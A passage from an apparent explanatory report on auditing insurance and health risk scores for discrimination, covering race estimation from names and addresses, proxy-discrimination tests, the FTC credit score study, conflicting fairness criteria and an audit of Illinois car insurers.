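BIFSG also uses first names, multiplying once more by the share of each race with that first name. If a Hillside Carter has a first name ten times as common among Black people as among white people, the odds change from 2 against 12 to 20 against 12, and the chance of being Black rises to 63%. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) provides a commonly used list of 4,250 first names, collected from mortgage applications, so names more common among groups with fewer homeowners may be missing or undercounted.

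Both methods assume that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, since relatives often live near each other. Greengard and Gelman's *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) corrects for this with voter files, which show how common each surname is in each place.

Surnames are more informative for Hispanic and Asian people than for Black people, because many Black and white Americans share surnames such as Johnson and Brown. For Black people, BISG has to rely mainly on the address. It still works well by some measures, and had a published AUC of 0.93 for Black people when a credit bureau used it to add race to its files for *Trends in medical debt in the United States*.

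### Errors that follow neighbourhood and income

Auditors often label each person with their most likely race. In the invented state, this method classifies every Carter in Hillside as white, including the two who are Black, and every Carter in Eastside as Black, including the three who are white.

Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, found the same pattern among real people. They ran BISG on the voter files of Florida and North Carolina and compared its labels with voters' self-reported race. It misclassified about 15% of all voters, including about a third of Black voters and 7% of white voters. The error rate for Black voters approached 50% in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and 100% in the richest tracts. For white voters, it was highest in the poorest tracts. Errors also varied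 with home ownership. Baeder and colleagues cite a study of lending in which BISG got worse at identifying Black and Hispanic people as their credit scores and incomes rose.

This is a particular problem for an audit of housing or credit records, because the auditor guesses race from the address and then tests whether records closely tied to the address are linked to race. For example, the method counts Black homeowners in places like Hillside as white, and the people it labels Black live mostly in poorer tracts, where more people rent. Home ownership will therefore probably look more closely linked to race than it is.

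Argyle and Barber reduced the error rate for Black voters in Florida from 34% to 23% by adding facts about each voter and neighbourhood, including economic ones. Adding such facts would help a study of voting, but in an audit of income or housing records it would make guesses about race depend even more on the kind of facts being tested. Using names alone avoids the address and can work for some groups. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) compared methods on 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had reported their race. Surnames alone identified Hispanic and Asian owners better than BISG or BIFSG, but were much worse for Black owners.

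### What estimated race does to an audit

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured how these errors change the result of an audit. They took 1.85 million licensed drivers from North Carolina's voter file, which records reported race. They gave each driver the average car insurance quote for their ZIP code, age group and sex, always for a standard driver with good credit and a clean record. They then measured price gaps using reported race, and again using the most likely race according to BIFSG.

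With reported race, Black drivers' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white drivers'. Mislabelling by itself shrinks this gap, because the average for any labelled group is a mixture:

average for people labelled Black = the true average of each race × that race's share of the people labelled Black, added up

Of the voters whom BIFSG labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white, which puts that group's average $2.08 above the true white average. Of those it labelled white, 11% were Black, which raises that group's average by $0.37. The measured gap is therefore $1.71 instead of the true $2.66. Xin and colleagues prove that the spread between groups must shrink if as many Black people are labelled white as white people are labelled Black. Here the gap shrank even though 140,072 Black voters were labelled white and only 82,036 white voters were labelled Black.

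That calculation assumes that mislabelled people pay the average premium for their race. When Xin and colleagues used the actual premiums, the gap based on estimated race was $3.42, or 29% too large. It was still about 30% too large after they adjusted for age, sex and ZIP code income, poverty and unemployment. The adjusted gaps for Hispanic and Asian drivers barely changed.

An auditor can either assign each person to one group or use the probabilities as weights, counting each Carter in Eastside as 89% Black and 11% white. The error can go either way, as two cases show. In the first, the price depends only on the tract and is $120 in Eastside and $100 in Hillside. In the second, the price depends on a personal record, such as a thin credit file, and in both tracts Black Carters pay $120 on average and white Carters pay $100.

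| What sets the price | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tract | $14 | $20 | $14 |
| A personal record | $20 | $15 | $11 |

Labels exaggerate a gap that comes from the neighbourhood, and both methods understate a gap that comes from personal records. Probabilities are correct for the neighbourhood gap only because people with the same name in the same tract all pay the same price, whatever their race. Baeder and colleagues give an example of a gap in personal records. The share of voters registered as Democrats in North Carolina was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters, but the estimate from BISG probabilities was 30.5 points. A health score that combines area-level measures with personal credit records could have both errors, and the auditor would not know which was larger.

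BIRDiE, a newer method, assumes instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. It estimated the difference in party registration at 49.2 points. In Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez's test, it also came close to the true gaps among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. It did worse on gaps involving Asian borrowers, probably because surnames also indicate which country a family came from. No method was best for every purpose. BISG and BIFSG both got the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers wrong.

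Xin and colleagues recommend treating an audit based on estimated race as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination or of its absence. This matters in Colorado, where the draft test for life insurers relies on BIFSG. Xin and colleagues suggest getting reported race through trusted third parties or secure linking where possible, and otherwise giving the range of gaps that the data allow instead of a single figure. An insurer could also ask a random sample of customers for their race and check the estimates against the answers. Estimating race for more customers would not help, because the errors are systematic. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, show that the usual margins of error in such audits are also wrong when a fixed formula sets the prices.

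### The privacy objection

Many people do not want an insurer to know their race. They may suspect that it will affect their cover, or feel that the question is none of the insurer's business. An insurer that has the information could misuse it or lose it in a data breach. Estimating race raises a further objection, because it assigns a race, possibly the wrong one, to people who chose not to answer.

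One reply is that an insurer that wants to discriminate already has customers' names and addresses, so it could use BISG to estimate their race. Keeping race out of its files therefore gives customers limited protection from deliberate discrimination and makes accidental discrimination much harder to find.

A better reply is to keep the race data away from the people who set prices. A third party can hold customers' reported race, match it to the insurer's prices and send back only the results for each group. Xin and colleagues favour this approach, which the British government has also explored. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) aims for similar protection when race is estimated. The third party should withhold results for very small groups, since an average for two people reveals a lot about each. This arrangement addresses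 the fear that an insurer will use race in pricing, but it doesn't satisfy people who want to keep their race from everyone. They need to be able to decline without someone guessing their race, even though this leaves gaps in the audit.

### Comparing rich and poor

A score can also harm poor people of every race. The American Academy of Actuaries lists income among the characteristics insurers could test for unfair discrimination. An auditor sorts members into bands, such as fifths of household income or of a neighbourhood deprivation index, and compares scores, prices or refusals across the bands. Household income is the better measure where the data exist, because many poor people live outside poor neighbourhoods, as Knox and colleagues found among Medicaid members.

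The comparison becomes circular if income is one of the model's inputs. Suppose a model adds $200 to the premium of everyone earning less than $30,000. People just below that line will pay $200 more than similar people just above it, which the auditor could have read from the formula. This difference does not show whether the extra charge is justified.

Checking calibration in each income band does not solve this. A model that uses income learns the average outcome at each income level, so its predictions will match the average outcome in every band almost automatically. If Beth's group were the lowest income band, the model would pass the check even though it overstates the risk of every healthy person in the group.

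The same circularity can arise even when income is not an input. Data companies' income estimates and the Area Deprivation Index both draw on home values, so if a model uses home values, bands based on either measure will partly repeat the model's inputs.

An auditor can avoid this by using a measure of poverty the model has not used, such as the incomes that a sample of members report in a survey. The auditor should also compare people in equal health across the bands, using examinations or blood tests instead of past bills to measure health. If healthy people in the poorest band get higher risk scores than healthy people in the richest, the model is raising their scores because of other people's illnesses.

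## Testing whether a record stands in for race or another protected trait

In the owner and tenant example, renting had no effect on health within either racial group, so all of its weight in the model came from its link to race. Real records are rarely so simple. Unpaid debts may predict illness partly because hardship damages health and partly because people with debts are more likely to belong to a group that gets worse care. An auditor who knows or has estimated each customer's race can work out how much of a record's weight comes from each source.

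### What counts as proxy discrimination

*Proxy discrimination* occurs when a permitted variable gets some or all of its weight because it reveals a protected trait. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) set two conditions for it. Using the variable must have a *disparate impact*, meaning that a rule neutral on its face burdens a protected group more than others. The variable must also be useful to the company at least partly because of its link to that group.

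In one hypothetical case, a life insurer's software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. People often join because cancer runs in their family, so membership predicts claims by revealing genetic risk. Charging members more is therefore proxy discrimination on genetic information. It also has a disparate impact by race, because the higher price falls mainly on Black applicants. But membership does not stand in for race, because it would predict claims equally well among people of one race.

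This conclusion assumes, as Prince and Schwarcz state, that factors such as income and access to care explain racial differences in life expectancy. If the insurer's model omits those factors, it might also give weight to membership because membership correlates with race. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives a plainer example, in which shopping at a men's clothing store predicts car insurance claims because it reveals the driver's sex.

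A record can stand in for race or another protected trait without anyone intending it. Historically, though, the term meant choosing a stand-in on purpose. After legislators banned racial discrimination in lending and insurance, many firms refused to serve mostly Black areas, a practice known as redlining. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) cites a federal survey from the 1960s that found many financial institutions redlining.

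Statistical tests of a model can miss the deliberate use of a record as a stand-in for race. Prince and Schwarcz cite studies that found redlined areas were less risky than firms' refusals to do business there implied. A test of whether ZIP codes predict claims through race might therefore find nothing, because the firms were avoiding Black customers rather than claims. Evidence of intent has to come from documents and witnesses.

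### Why leaving race out does not remove it

Suppose an insurer has 2,000 customers, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 200 people have low credit, compared with 600 in group B. Each customer's expected cost is $1,000 a year, plus $200 if they have low credit and $300 if they belong to group B. The insurer does not record group and charges each customer the average expected cost of everyone with the same credit status.

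The 1,200 customers with good credit are 800 people from group A, who cost $1,000 each, and 400 from group B, who cost $1,300. Their average is $1,100. The 800 with low credit are 200 people from group A at $1,200 and 600 from group B at $1,500, which makes an average of $1,425. The insurer therefore charges $325 more for low credit, although low credit adds only $200 to anyone's cost. The other $125 comes from group membership:

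weight of low credit = its own effect + group effect × (share of group B among low credit − share of group B among good credit)

$325 = $200 + $300 × (75% − 33.3%)

Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. When a model leaves out something that affects the outcome, any variable related to it takes on part of its effect. The extra term in the formula would be zero, and there would be no bias, if group B cost no more than group A or if low credit were equally common in both.

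Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give a version that holds for any model, however complicated. With two groups, it is:

price without the trait = (expected cost in A × share of A among people with this record) + (expected cost in B × share of B among people with this record)

The insurer never estimates anyone's group. It averages past costs, and three-quarters of the people with low credit are from group B. A calibration check would not reveal the effect of this mix, because customers with low credit cost $1,425 on average. A customer from group A with low credit pays $1,425 but has an expected cost of $1,200, and $150 of that $225 difference would remain even if credit were weighted only for its own effect on cost.

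Leaving out race can also make the record look less important than it is. If group B cost $300 less instead of $300 more, the weight of low credit would be $200 − $125, or $75.

Whether better data would remove the bias depends on why the trait predicts cost. Prince and Schwarcz describe three possibilities:

| Type | Why the trait predicts the outcome | Their example | Effect of better data |
|---|---|---|---|
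| Causal | The trait itself causes the outcome | The gene for Huntington's disease | None, because nothing else predicts as well |
| Opaque | The trait is linked to a cause that nobody can yet measure | Sex and careful driving | It helps once someone can measure the cause |
| Indirect | The trait is linked to a measurable cause that the model lacks | Sex and height, for a job that needs tall people | Adding the cause removes the need for a stand-in |

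If the $300 in the worked example came entirely from the distance to a good hospital, an insurer that added this distance to its model would attribute $200 to low credit, without recording anyone's group. Most of the likely causes of racial differences in health are social, like this one, but they are hard to measure. Prince and Schwarcz point out that a model given more records may instead just become better at identifying the group.

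They argue that artificial intelligence will "inevitably" find stand-ins for a trait when the law withholds it and the other data cannot directly capture its predictive power. That is probably right given enough records, but the argument doesn't establish whether the proxy effect is a large or tiny part of a record's weight.

### Adding the trait to the model

The most direct test is to fit the model with and without the protected trait and compare the record's weight in each. In the worked example, adding group lowers the weight of low credit by 38%, from $325 to $200.

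Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, describes the extreme case, in which a bank finds that a changed surname and the number of joint accounts predict loan default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both lose all predictive power, because they had predicted default only by showing who was divorced.

Huang and Hooker flag a record if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original weight, a threshold they describe as a judgement. They applied this rule to car insurance quotes that ProPublica collected from 34 Illinois companies, all for the same imaginary driver in different ZIP codes. The record was the state's figure for average claims in each ZIP code, and the trait was whether most residents were not white. Under the usual formula for margins of error, no company's shift was significant. That formula treats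 the two fitted weights as independent, although both come from the same prices and so rise and fall together. Correcting it cut the margin of error by 92% on average, which made all 34 shifts significant. Sixteen exceeded the 10% threshold, the largest at 22%.

This test can miss a proxy effect when an auditor runs it on prices, as Huang and Hooker did, instead of on claims. In the worked example, customers with low credit pay $1,425 and those with good credit pay $1,100, whatever their group. If the auditor explains prices by credit and then adds group, the weight of credit stays at $325, a shift of zero, even though $125 of it comes from group membership. The Illinois test found shifts because the companies' prices also depended on things the auditors had left out, such as the companies' own territories. Those shifts show that part of the link between price and local risk follows the racial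 makeup of neighbourhoods. They don't show whether the insurers' own rating factors predict claims because they reveal race, which an auditor can test only with customers' actual costs, illnesses or deaths.

Poor data on race makes the shift look too small. Suppose the auditor's race labels are wrong for one customer in five in both groups, regardless of credit. Adding the label to the worked example then lowers the weight of credit only to about $285, so the proxy effect appears to be $40 when it is actually $125. The label captures only part of the group effect, so the weight of credit still includes much of the rest. Errors correlated with income or neighbourhood, such as those from methods that infer race from names and addresses, can distort the result less predictably.

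The test can also miss an effect spread over many records. If a model uses 40 related records, the weight of each may shift by less than 10%, even though together they account for most of the group effect. A model made of thousands of decision trees has no single weight for each record to compare. In both cases it makes more sense to compare each person's predictions from the two models.

### The Federal Trade Commission's car insurance study

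The largest past use of this test was in car insurance. In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to find out whether credit-based insurance scores were a proxy for race. These scores resemble credit-based mortality scores but predict insurance claims. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used policies from 2000 and 2001, supplied by five companies with 27% of the market, according to the trade publication insideARM.

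Scores differed greatly by race. Among Black customers, 26% scored in the lowest tenth of all customers and 3% in the highest tenth. For Hispanic customers, the figures were 19% and 5%. The typical Black customer scored at the 23rd percentile and the typical white customer at the 54th. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income raised the typical Black customer's score only to the 27th percentile.

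The FTC first checked whether scores predicted claims among people of the same race. They did in every group, so scores could not be only a stand-in for race. It then checked whether payouts differed by race after adjusting for other risk factors but not scores, because scores could act as a stand-in only where such a difference existed. Insurers paid out 48% more for Black customers than for white customers on injuries to other people, 43% more on collision damage, and 63% more on theft and other damage to the customer's car. There was no such difference for damage to other people's property.

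Finally, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its models. Before this change, the lowest-scoring tenth of customers cost 2.20 times as much in injury claims as the highest-scoring tenth. Adding the variables reduced that ratio to 2.10. The ratio also fell from 2.03 to 1.93 for collision damage and from 1.95 to 1.74 for theft and similar losses. For damage to other people's property, the estimate for the lowest tenth rose slightly, whereas a proxy effect would have lowered it.

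The FTC also calculated how much each record raised the average predicted cost of Black and Hispanic customers, then repeated the calculation using the weights from the models that included race, ethnicity and income.

| Record added to the model | Black customers, usual weight | Black customers, adjusted weight | Hispanic customers, usual weight | Hispanic customers, adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
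| Credit score | +10.0% | +8.9% | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Local risk | +5.4% | +4.7% | +3.3% | +2.2% |
| Past claims | +2.4% | +2.2% | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| Years with the insurer | +0.4% | +0.1% | +2.4% | +1.9% |

The proxy effect of credit scores accounted for 1.1 points of the 10-point increase for Black customers and 0.7 points of the 4.2-point increase for Hispanic customers. Proportionally, this effect was similar to or smaller than that of the other records. The FTC concluded that scores had little effect as a proxy for race. It also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller racial gaps.

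Four of the five FTC commissioners approved the report. Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, objected that the insurers had supplied their data voluntarily and that nobody could check it independently. The FTC could have ordered them to supply records under oath, as it had with 99 oil companies in a study of petrol prices. The data included no actual premiums. Poor and minority customers were underrepresented, so the staff gave their records extra weight. For some people, the staff had estimated race from the census block or a Hispanic surname. Harbour thought the true proxy effect might be larger. Leibowitz (2007), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, called the results "no cause for celebration" but supported publication.

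Harbour is right that errors in estimated race hide part of a proxy effect, but they probably do not overturn the FTC's finding. In the worked example, mislabelling one customer in five hid two-thirds of the effect. If the FTC's errors hid as much, the true figure for Black customers would be about 3.3 of the 10 points, which is three times as large but still less than half. The large drop in the theft models, however, may exaggerate the proxy effect. The FTC measured local risk from accident claims, which were a poor guide to car theft, so race may have stood in for neighbourhood crime in those models.

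The choice of outcome is a more serious limit. The FTC measured what insurers paid out, and people who can afford a small repair may never claim for it. Barry and Charpentier describe later hearings on credit scores at which public officials argued that the scores predicted who would file a claim after an accident, not who would have an accident. If so, the scores partly measure a lack of money. The FTC had income figures only for neighbourhoods, so adjusting for income would have removed little of this effect.

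A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), accused the FTC of playing down the racial impact of the scores. The FTC's figures support the complaint in one respect, because 8.9 of the 10 points remained after the correction, and Black customers had higher predicted costs with or without it. Scores can have a small proxy effect and still have a large disparate impact, so an insurer cannot use the 1.1 points as evidence that its scores affect racial groups equally.

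Race may be related differently to car claims, illness and death, so measuring the proxy effect of a credit-based mortality score requires repeating the test on deaths.

### Predicting the trait from the records

An auditor can also train a model to predict race or another protected trait from the other variables in the records, then measure the model's accuracy, usually as an AUC. This test needs no data on costs or deaths, so a company can run it before it has sold a policy.

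In the worked example, 60% of group B has low credit and 80% of group A has good credit, so the AUC for predicting group from credit is 0.70. The AUC would be the same if group B cost $300 more than group A, $300 less or the same amount, though in the last case credit would have no proxy effect. Omitted-variable bias requires a link between the record and the group and a link between the group and the outcome, and the test measures only the first.

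The AUC can also make a record look harmless when the record predicts cost only through its link to group membership. Suppose 45% of group B and 40% of group A have changed address recently, and that moving has no effect on cost. Recent moves then predict group membership with an AUC of 0.525, barely better than guessing. A model that used only this record would still charge movers about $15 more, only because group B makes up a slightly larger share of movers than of non-movers.

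Testing records one by one misses how well they identify a person's group when combined. If ten records each had the same rates in the two groups as low credit does, and were unrelated to one another within each group, any one of them would identify a person's group correctly 70% of the time, and all ten together would do so 91% of the time. Removing ZIP codes or another obvious stand-in may therefore achieve little if the model keeps dozens of less obvious ones.

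The test is most useful for ruling out stand-ins for race. If a flexible model using all the records together cannot predict race better than chance, and the data on race are reliable, no combination of the records can stand in for it. Money and housing records will usually predict race better than chance, and the auditor must then find out whether race affects the outcome. The auditor also needs reported race, because housing records will easily predict a race guessed from addresses.

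The American Insurance Association, a trade body for insurers, used roughly this definition of a proxy in a letter published by the NAIC. It asked whether one could tell a person's race from their insurance score, or whether the score took the place of race, and relied on the FTC's finding that scores predict claims within each racial group. By that standard, the credit record in the worked example is not a proxy, because low credit adds $200 within both groups. Yet the insurer charges $125 too much for low credit. A record can have both a real effect of its own and a proxy effect, and predicting claims within groups shows only that it has a real effect.

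### Comparing prices with a discrimination-free price

The third test measures the proxy effect in each person's price. It uses what Lindholm and colleagues call a discrimination-free price, which they developed in earlier work. The insurer first fits a model that includes the protected trait. It then calculates the expected cost for a person with given records in each group, and averages the results using each group's share of all customers:

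discrimination-free price = (expected cost in A × share of A among all customers) + (expected cost in B × share of B among all customers)

The only difference from the price without the trait is the assumed chance of belonging to group B. That chance is now 50% for everyone, instead of 75% for someone with low credit, so the credit record no longer affects the price as a clue to group.

| | Good credit | Low credit | Gap |
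|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, group A | $1,000 | $1,200 | $200 |
| Expected cost, group B | $1,300 | $1,500 | $200 |
| Price from a model without group | $1,100 | $1,425 | $325 |
| Discrimination-free price | $1,150 | $1,350 | $200 |

The proxy effect makes the price $75 too high for customers with low credit and $50 too low for those with good credit. Prices with and without this effect both average $1,230 per customer, which equals the average cost. Deleting the $300 group effect from the fitted model would give prices of $1,000 and $1,200, and the insurer would lose an average of $150 per customer.

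Prince and Schwarcz recommend a similar method, which the economists Pope and Sydnor published in 2011. The model is trained on data that includes the protected trait, then treats everyone as having its population average. In an additive example like this one, the two methods give the same prices. Prince and Schwarcz worry that learning how much more one group costs might tempt an insurer to discriminate deliberately.

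How much of a record's weight is legitimate can depend on which customers the insurer has. Suppose that low credit adds $200 to costs in group A but $400 in group B, perhaps because hospitals near group B turn away people with unpaid bills. If the groups are equal in size, the discrimination-free price for low credit is $300 above the price for good credit. If only 20% of customers are in group B, the difference is $240. Two companies could therefore use the same method on people with the same risks and reach different answers. With equal groups, the discrimination-free prices would also bring in only $1,270 per customer against an average cost of $1,290, so the insurer would have to add $20 to every price to cover its costs.

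Segregation causes a harder problem for area-level measures, because the method needs the expected cost of a group A customer in every neighbourhood, including those where no one from group A lives. The model has to extrapolate the missing costs from other neighbourhoods, and different models may give quite different estimates. Counting the people of each race with each combination of records would show where the price depends on this extrapolation.

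Discrimination-free prices can still differ between groups. In the worked example, group B pays an average of $1,270 and group A $1,190, because more people in group B have low credit. The $80 difference is a disparate impact with no proxy effect. Lindholm and colleagues make the same point with an invented portfolio in which the protected trait does not improve the prediction of claims. The accurate price in that portfolio cannot discriminate by proxy, yet it fails all three of the most common tests of fairness between groups, which compare prices and errors. "Discrimination-free" is the name of a calculation that removes what a record reveals about a person's group and keeps everything else, including the effects of any past discrimination that gave people low credit.

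### When the group effect comes from unequal care

None of the three tests shows why group B costs $300 more. Insurers have misread such differences before. In 1884 Massachusetts banned life insurers from charging Black customers different premiums. Barry and Charpentier describe how Frederick Hoffman, supported by the insurer Prudential, responded with an 1896 book on the higher death rate of Black Americans. Hoffman blamed race itself, where others would have looked at living conditions, and argued that the only lawful course was not to insure Black people at all. His mistake is easy to repeat with a modern model, because the $300 is what remains after the model has accounted for credit, so it reflects everything else that differs between the groups, including how doctors and hospitals treat them.

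Suppose the $300 arises because doctors miss early disease in group B, whose members then need expensive emergency care. By the weight-shift test, $125 of the $325 still comes from group membership, which is correct. But the insurer is now charging people with low credit for the failings of other people's doctors. The discrimination-free price still includes the cost of those failings, but spreads the $300 evenly so that every customer pays $150. That may be a fair way to share a cost that no customer caused, but it does not make the care more equal.

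Unequal care can also be part of the record's own effect, where none of the tests will detect it. Suppose half of the $200 for low credit exists because clinics refuse appointments to people with unpaid bills, who later end up in hospital. Clinics do this equally in both groups, so adding group to the model does not change the $200, and the discrimination-free price includes all of it. More people in group B have low credit, so the group pays more of it. Under the definition, an auditor would be right to report that the proxy effect was gone.

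Less care can also mean lower costs, as it did for the Black patients in the Obermeyer data. Suppose group B is as ill as group A but costs $300 less because its members go without treatment. A model that omits group then gives low credit a weight of $75, and adding group raises it to $200. An auditor who looks only for weights that fall would miss this. A health plan using the model without group to choose whom a nurse should call would give too little priority to people with low credit, who are mostly from group B. Correcting the weight of credit would help, but the plan would still be ranking people by spending. Prince and Schwarcz mention a warning by Altenburger and Ho that the statistical correction may be unsuitable when a disparity comes from bias. The correction depends on the recorded outcome being accurate, and here spending understates how ill group B is.

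An auditor can learn more by running the weight-shift test twice, once on cost and once on a measure of health that does not depend on having seen a doctor, such as blood tests given to everyone in a sample. If group B costs more but is no sicker, the $300 probably reflects how providers treat and bill its members, and a health score has no reason to include it. If group B costs more and is also sicker, the $300 reflects real illness, which may come from years of worse care. In that case, a life insurer that removed the proxy effect would stop charging people with low credit for it, but a hospital that did the same would move nurses away from people who are, on average, more likely to need them.

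## Testing for unequal prices, decisions and errors

In the 2,000-customer example, group B pays more than group A on average even at discrimination-free prices, because low credit is three times as common in group B. Whether that is unfair depends on what the auditor compares the price with.

### Prices compared with each other and with costs

*Demographic parity* holds when average prices, or the shares of people approved, are the same across groups. To check it, the auditor averages what each group pays. Under the model without group data, customers with good credit pay $1,100 and those with low credit pay $1,425, so:

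average price in group A = 80% × $1,100 + 20% × $1,425 = $1,165

average price in group B = 40% × $1,100 + 60% × $1,425 = $1,295

The table compares these averages with three alternatives that each bring in the same total. The last two columns show each group's average price divided by its average expected cost.

| Price charged | Group A | Group B | Gap | A's price ÷ cost | B's price ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
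| Each person's expected cost | $1,040 | $1,420 | $380 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model without group data | $1,165 | $1,295 | $130 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Discrimination-free price | $1,190 | $1,270 | $80 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| One price for everybody | $1,230 | $1,230 | $0 | 1.18 | 0.87 |

Further down the table, the groups' prices get closer together, but their ratios of price to expected cost get further apart. Removing the proxy effect cuts the price gap from $130 to $80, but group A then pays $1.14 for each dollar of expected cost and group B pays 89 cents. Only the single price achieves demographic parity, and it doesn't use credit at all.

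Lindholm and colleagues use a stricter version of demographic parity, in which groups must have the same distribution of prices, not just the same average. They object that, under either version, whether an insurer may use a record depends on its mix of customers. If a rival's customers in groups A and B had low credit equally often, the rival could charge more for low credit and still meet the standard, while the insurer in the example could not, even though low credit adds the same $200 to costs at both companies.

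*Conditional demographic parity* requires equal average prices across groups only among people with the same accepted risk factors. If the regulator accepts credit as a risk factor, the model without group data passes, because everyone with low credit pays $1,425 in either group. If the regulator does not accept it, the whole $130 counts as a gap. A model can therefore pass this test even though $125 of low credit's effect on price comes from its link with group B.

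A model is calibrated within groups if, in each group, the average outcome of people who get the same prediction equals that prediction. The model without group data fails this test, because customers who pay $1,425 cost an average of $1,200 in group A and $1,500 in group B. Any price based on credit alone would also fail, because group B costs $300 more than group A at every level of credit.

### Errors in choosing people

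Many scores lead to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a nurse calls. The auditor can then compare two error rates across groups: the share of people who fall ill that the score missed, and the share of people who stay well that it flagged. *Equal error rates* means that both rates are the same in every group.

Suppose a health plan covers the same 2,000 people and has nurses call everyone with low credit. In group A, 100 people will go into hospital next year, and 40 of them have low credit. In group B, 200 people will go into hospital, and 150 of them have low credit.

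| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the nurses call | 200 | 600 |
| Hospital patients the score misses | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| People flagged who stay out of hospital | 160 of 900 (18%) | 450 of 800 (56%) |
| Share of those called who go into hospital | 20% | 25% |

Who is harmed most depends on how the flag is used. When the plan uses it to send a nurse, the sick people in group A lose most, because the score misses 60% of them. If a life insurer used it to refuse applicants, the healthy people in group B would lose most, because the score wrongly flags 56% of them.

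An auditor of a score that directs help should first check how many sick patients it misses in each group, using a measure of illness that does not depend on past care. The hospital model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, and its failure appeared only when its scores were compared with patients' health.

For premiums, comparing price with expected cost is more useful than checking for equal error rates. Error rates group people by the claims they turned out to make, which depend partly on luck, and an insurer has to set the price before those claims are known. Comparing price with cost can also mislead. Under the model without group data, Group B pays only 91 cents per dollar of cost, but whether that is generous depends on whether the group's extra $300 in cost comes from illness or from the way hospitals treat and bill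 its members.

For refusals, the error that matters is turning away people who would have stayed well. This error is hard to measure because an insurer does not follow the people it refuses. The insurer would have to match their names to death records years later.

### Why the criteria conflict

When illness is more common in one group, a score cannot usually satisfy all of these criteria at once. Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B will fall ill, and that a new score has equal error rates, flagging half of the ill and a tenth of the well in both groups. The share of flagged people who fall ill is:

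ill people flagged ÷ (ill people flagged + well people flagged)

In group A, the score flags 50 people who fall ill and 90 who stay well, so 36% of those flagged fall ill. In group B, it flags 100 who fall ill and 80 who stay well, so 56% of those flagged fall ill. The same flag means a different risk in each group, so the score is not calibrated within groups. It also fails demographic parity, because it flags 14% of group A and 18% of group B.

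Better prediction resolves only part of this conflict. A score that flagged every ill person and nobody else would have equal error rates and mean the same thing in both groups, but it would flag twice as many people in group B. Huang and Hooker cite proofs that several common criteria are incompatible unless the underlying rates are equal, and conclude that choosing a criterion is a moral as well as a technical commitment.

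Group A costs $1,040 on average and group B costs $1,420, so average prices can't be equal if they match each group's costs; they must differ by $380. Better data can widen a price gap. If the $300 came entirely from living far from a good hospital, adding distance to the model would remove the proxy effect but raise the gap between the groups from $130 to $380.

Lindholm and colleagues invented a portfolio in which an accurate price fails the three usual group tests, but this result needs a similar caution. Their version of calibration requires the full distribution of claims at a given price to be the same in each group. In the portfolio, one record determines a customer's average claim, and another, closely tied to the protected trait, determines how much claims vary around that average. The price equals the average cost in every group, so it would pass the simpler check on averages that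 an insurer is likely to run.

### The audit of 34 car insurers

In their May 2026 paper, Huang and Hooker also tested the ProPublica Illinois quotes behind their proxy results for conditional demographic parity. The quotes were for an imaginary 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry. They averaged $482 a year in the 104 ZIP codes, out of 923, where at least half the residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. That is 35.5% more, while the state's figure for average claims was only 11.6% higher in those 104 ZIP codes.

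For each company, Huang and Hooker fitted a formula of this kind:

log(price) = constant + b × (mostly non-white ZIP code) + c × log(average claims) + d × (in Chicago) + remainder

The number b measures the price gap left after allowing for claims and for being in Chicago. By this measure, drivers in mostly non-white ZIP codes paid an estimated 9% to 43% more across the 34 companies, or $34 to $158 a year.

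An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap until the data show one. Huang and Hooker started from the opposite assumption by using *equivalence testing*, which drug regulators use to check that a generic medicine works like the original. A company passes only if the whole margin of error around its gap lies within a tolerance set in advance. It fails if the whole margin lies outside the tolerance, and the result is "insufficient information" if the margin lies partly inside and partly outside.

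Huang and Hooker set two tolerances, and a company had to meet both. The price gap had to be under 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and the ratio of prices had to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 companies failed, and the smallest gap was nearly twice the dollar limit. Huang and Hooker write that no company's margin of error came near the upper limit for the ratio, but their company-by-company results contradict this. The margin of error was wholly above that limit for nine companies, straddled it for eight and was wholly inside the allowed range for 17. Half of the companies therefore failed only because of the 5% rule.

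The paper's statistical correction mattered less here than in the proxy test, because the gaps were so big that every company failed with or without it. The usual margin of error assumes random noise, but a pricing formula gives the same quote every time. The usual margin was 46% too large for one insurer and 44% too small for another.

It is harder to judge how much of these gaps is unjustified. The formula accounted for only two risk factors, and it applied state average claims from 2012 to 2014 to quotes from 2017. An insurer's own claims might explain some of its gap, an objection that the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, raised to ProPublica's original analysis. The results are good reason to ask the companies for their claims data.

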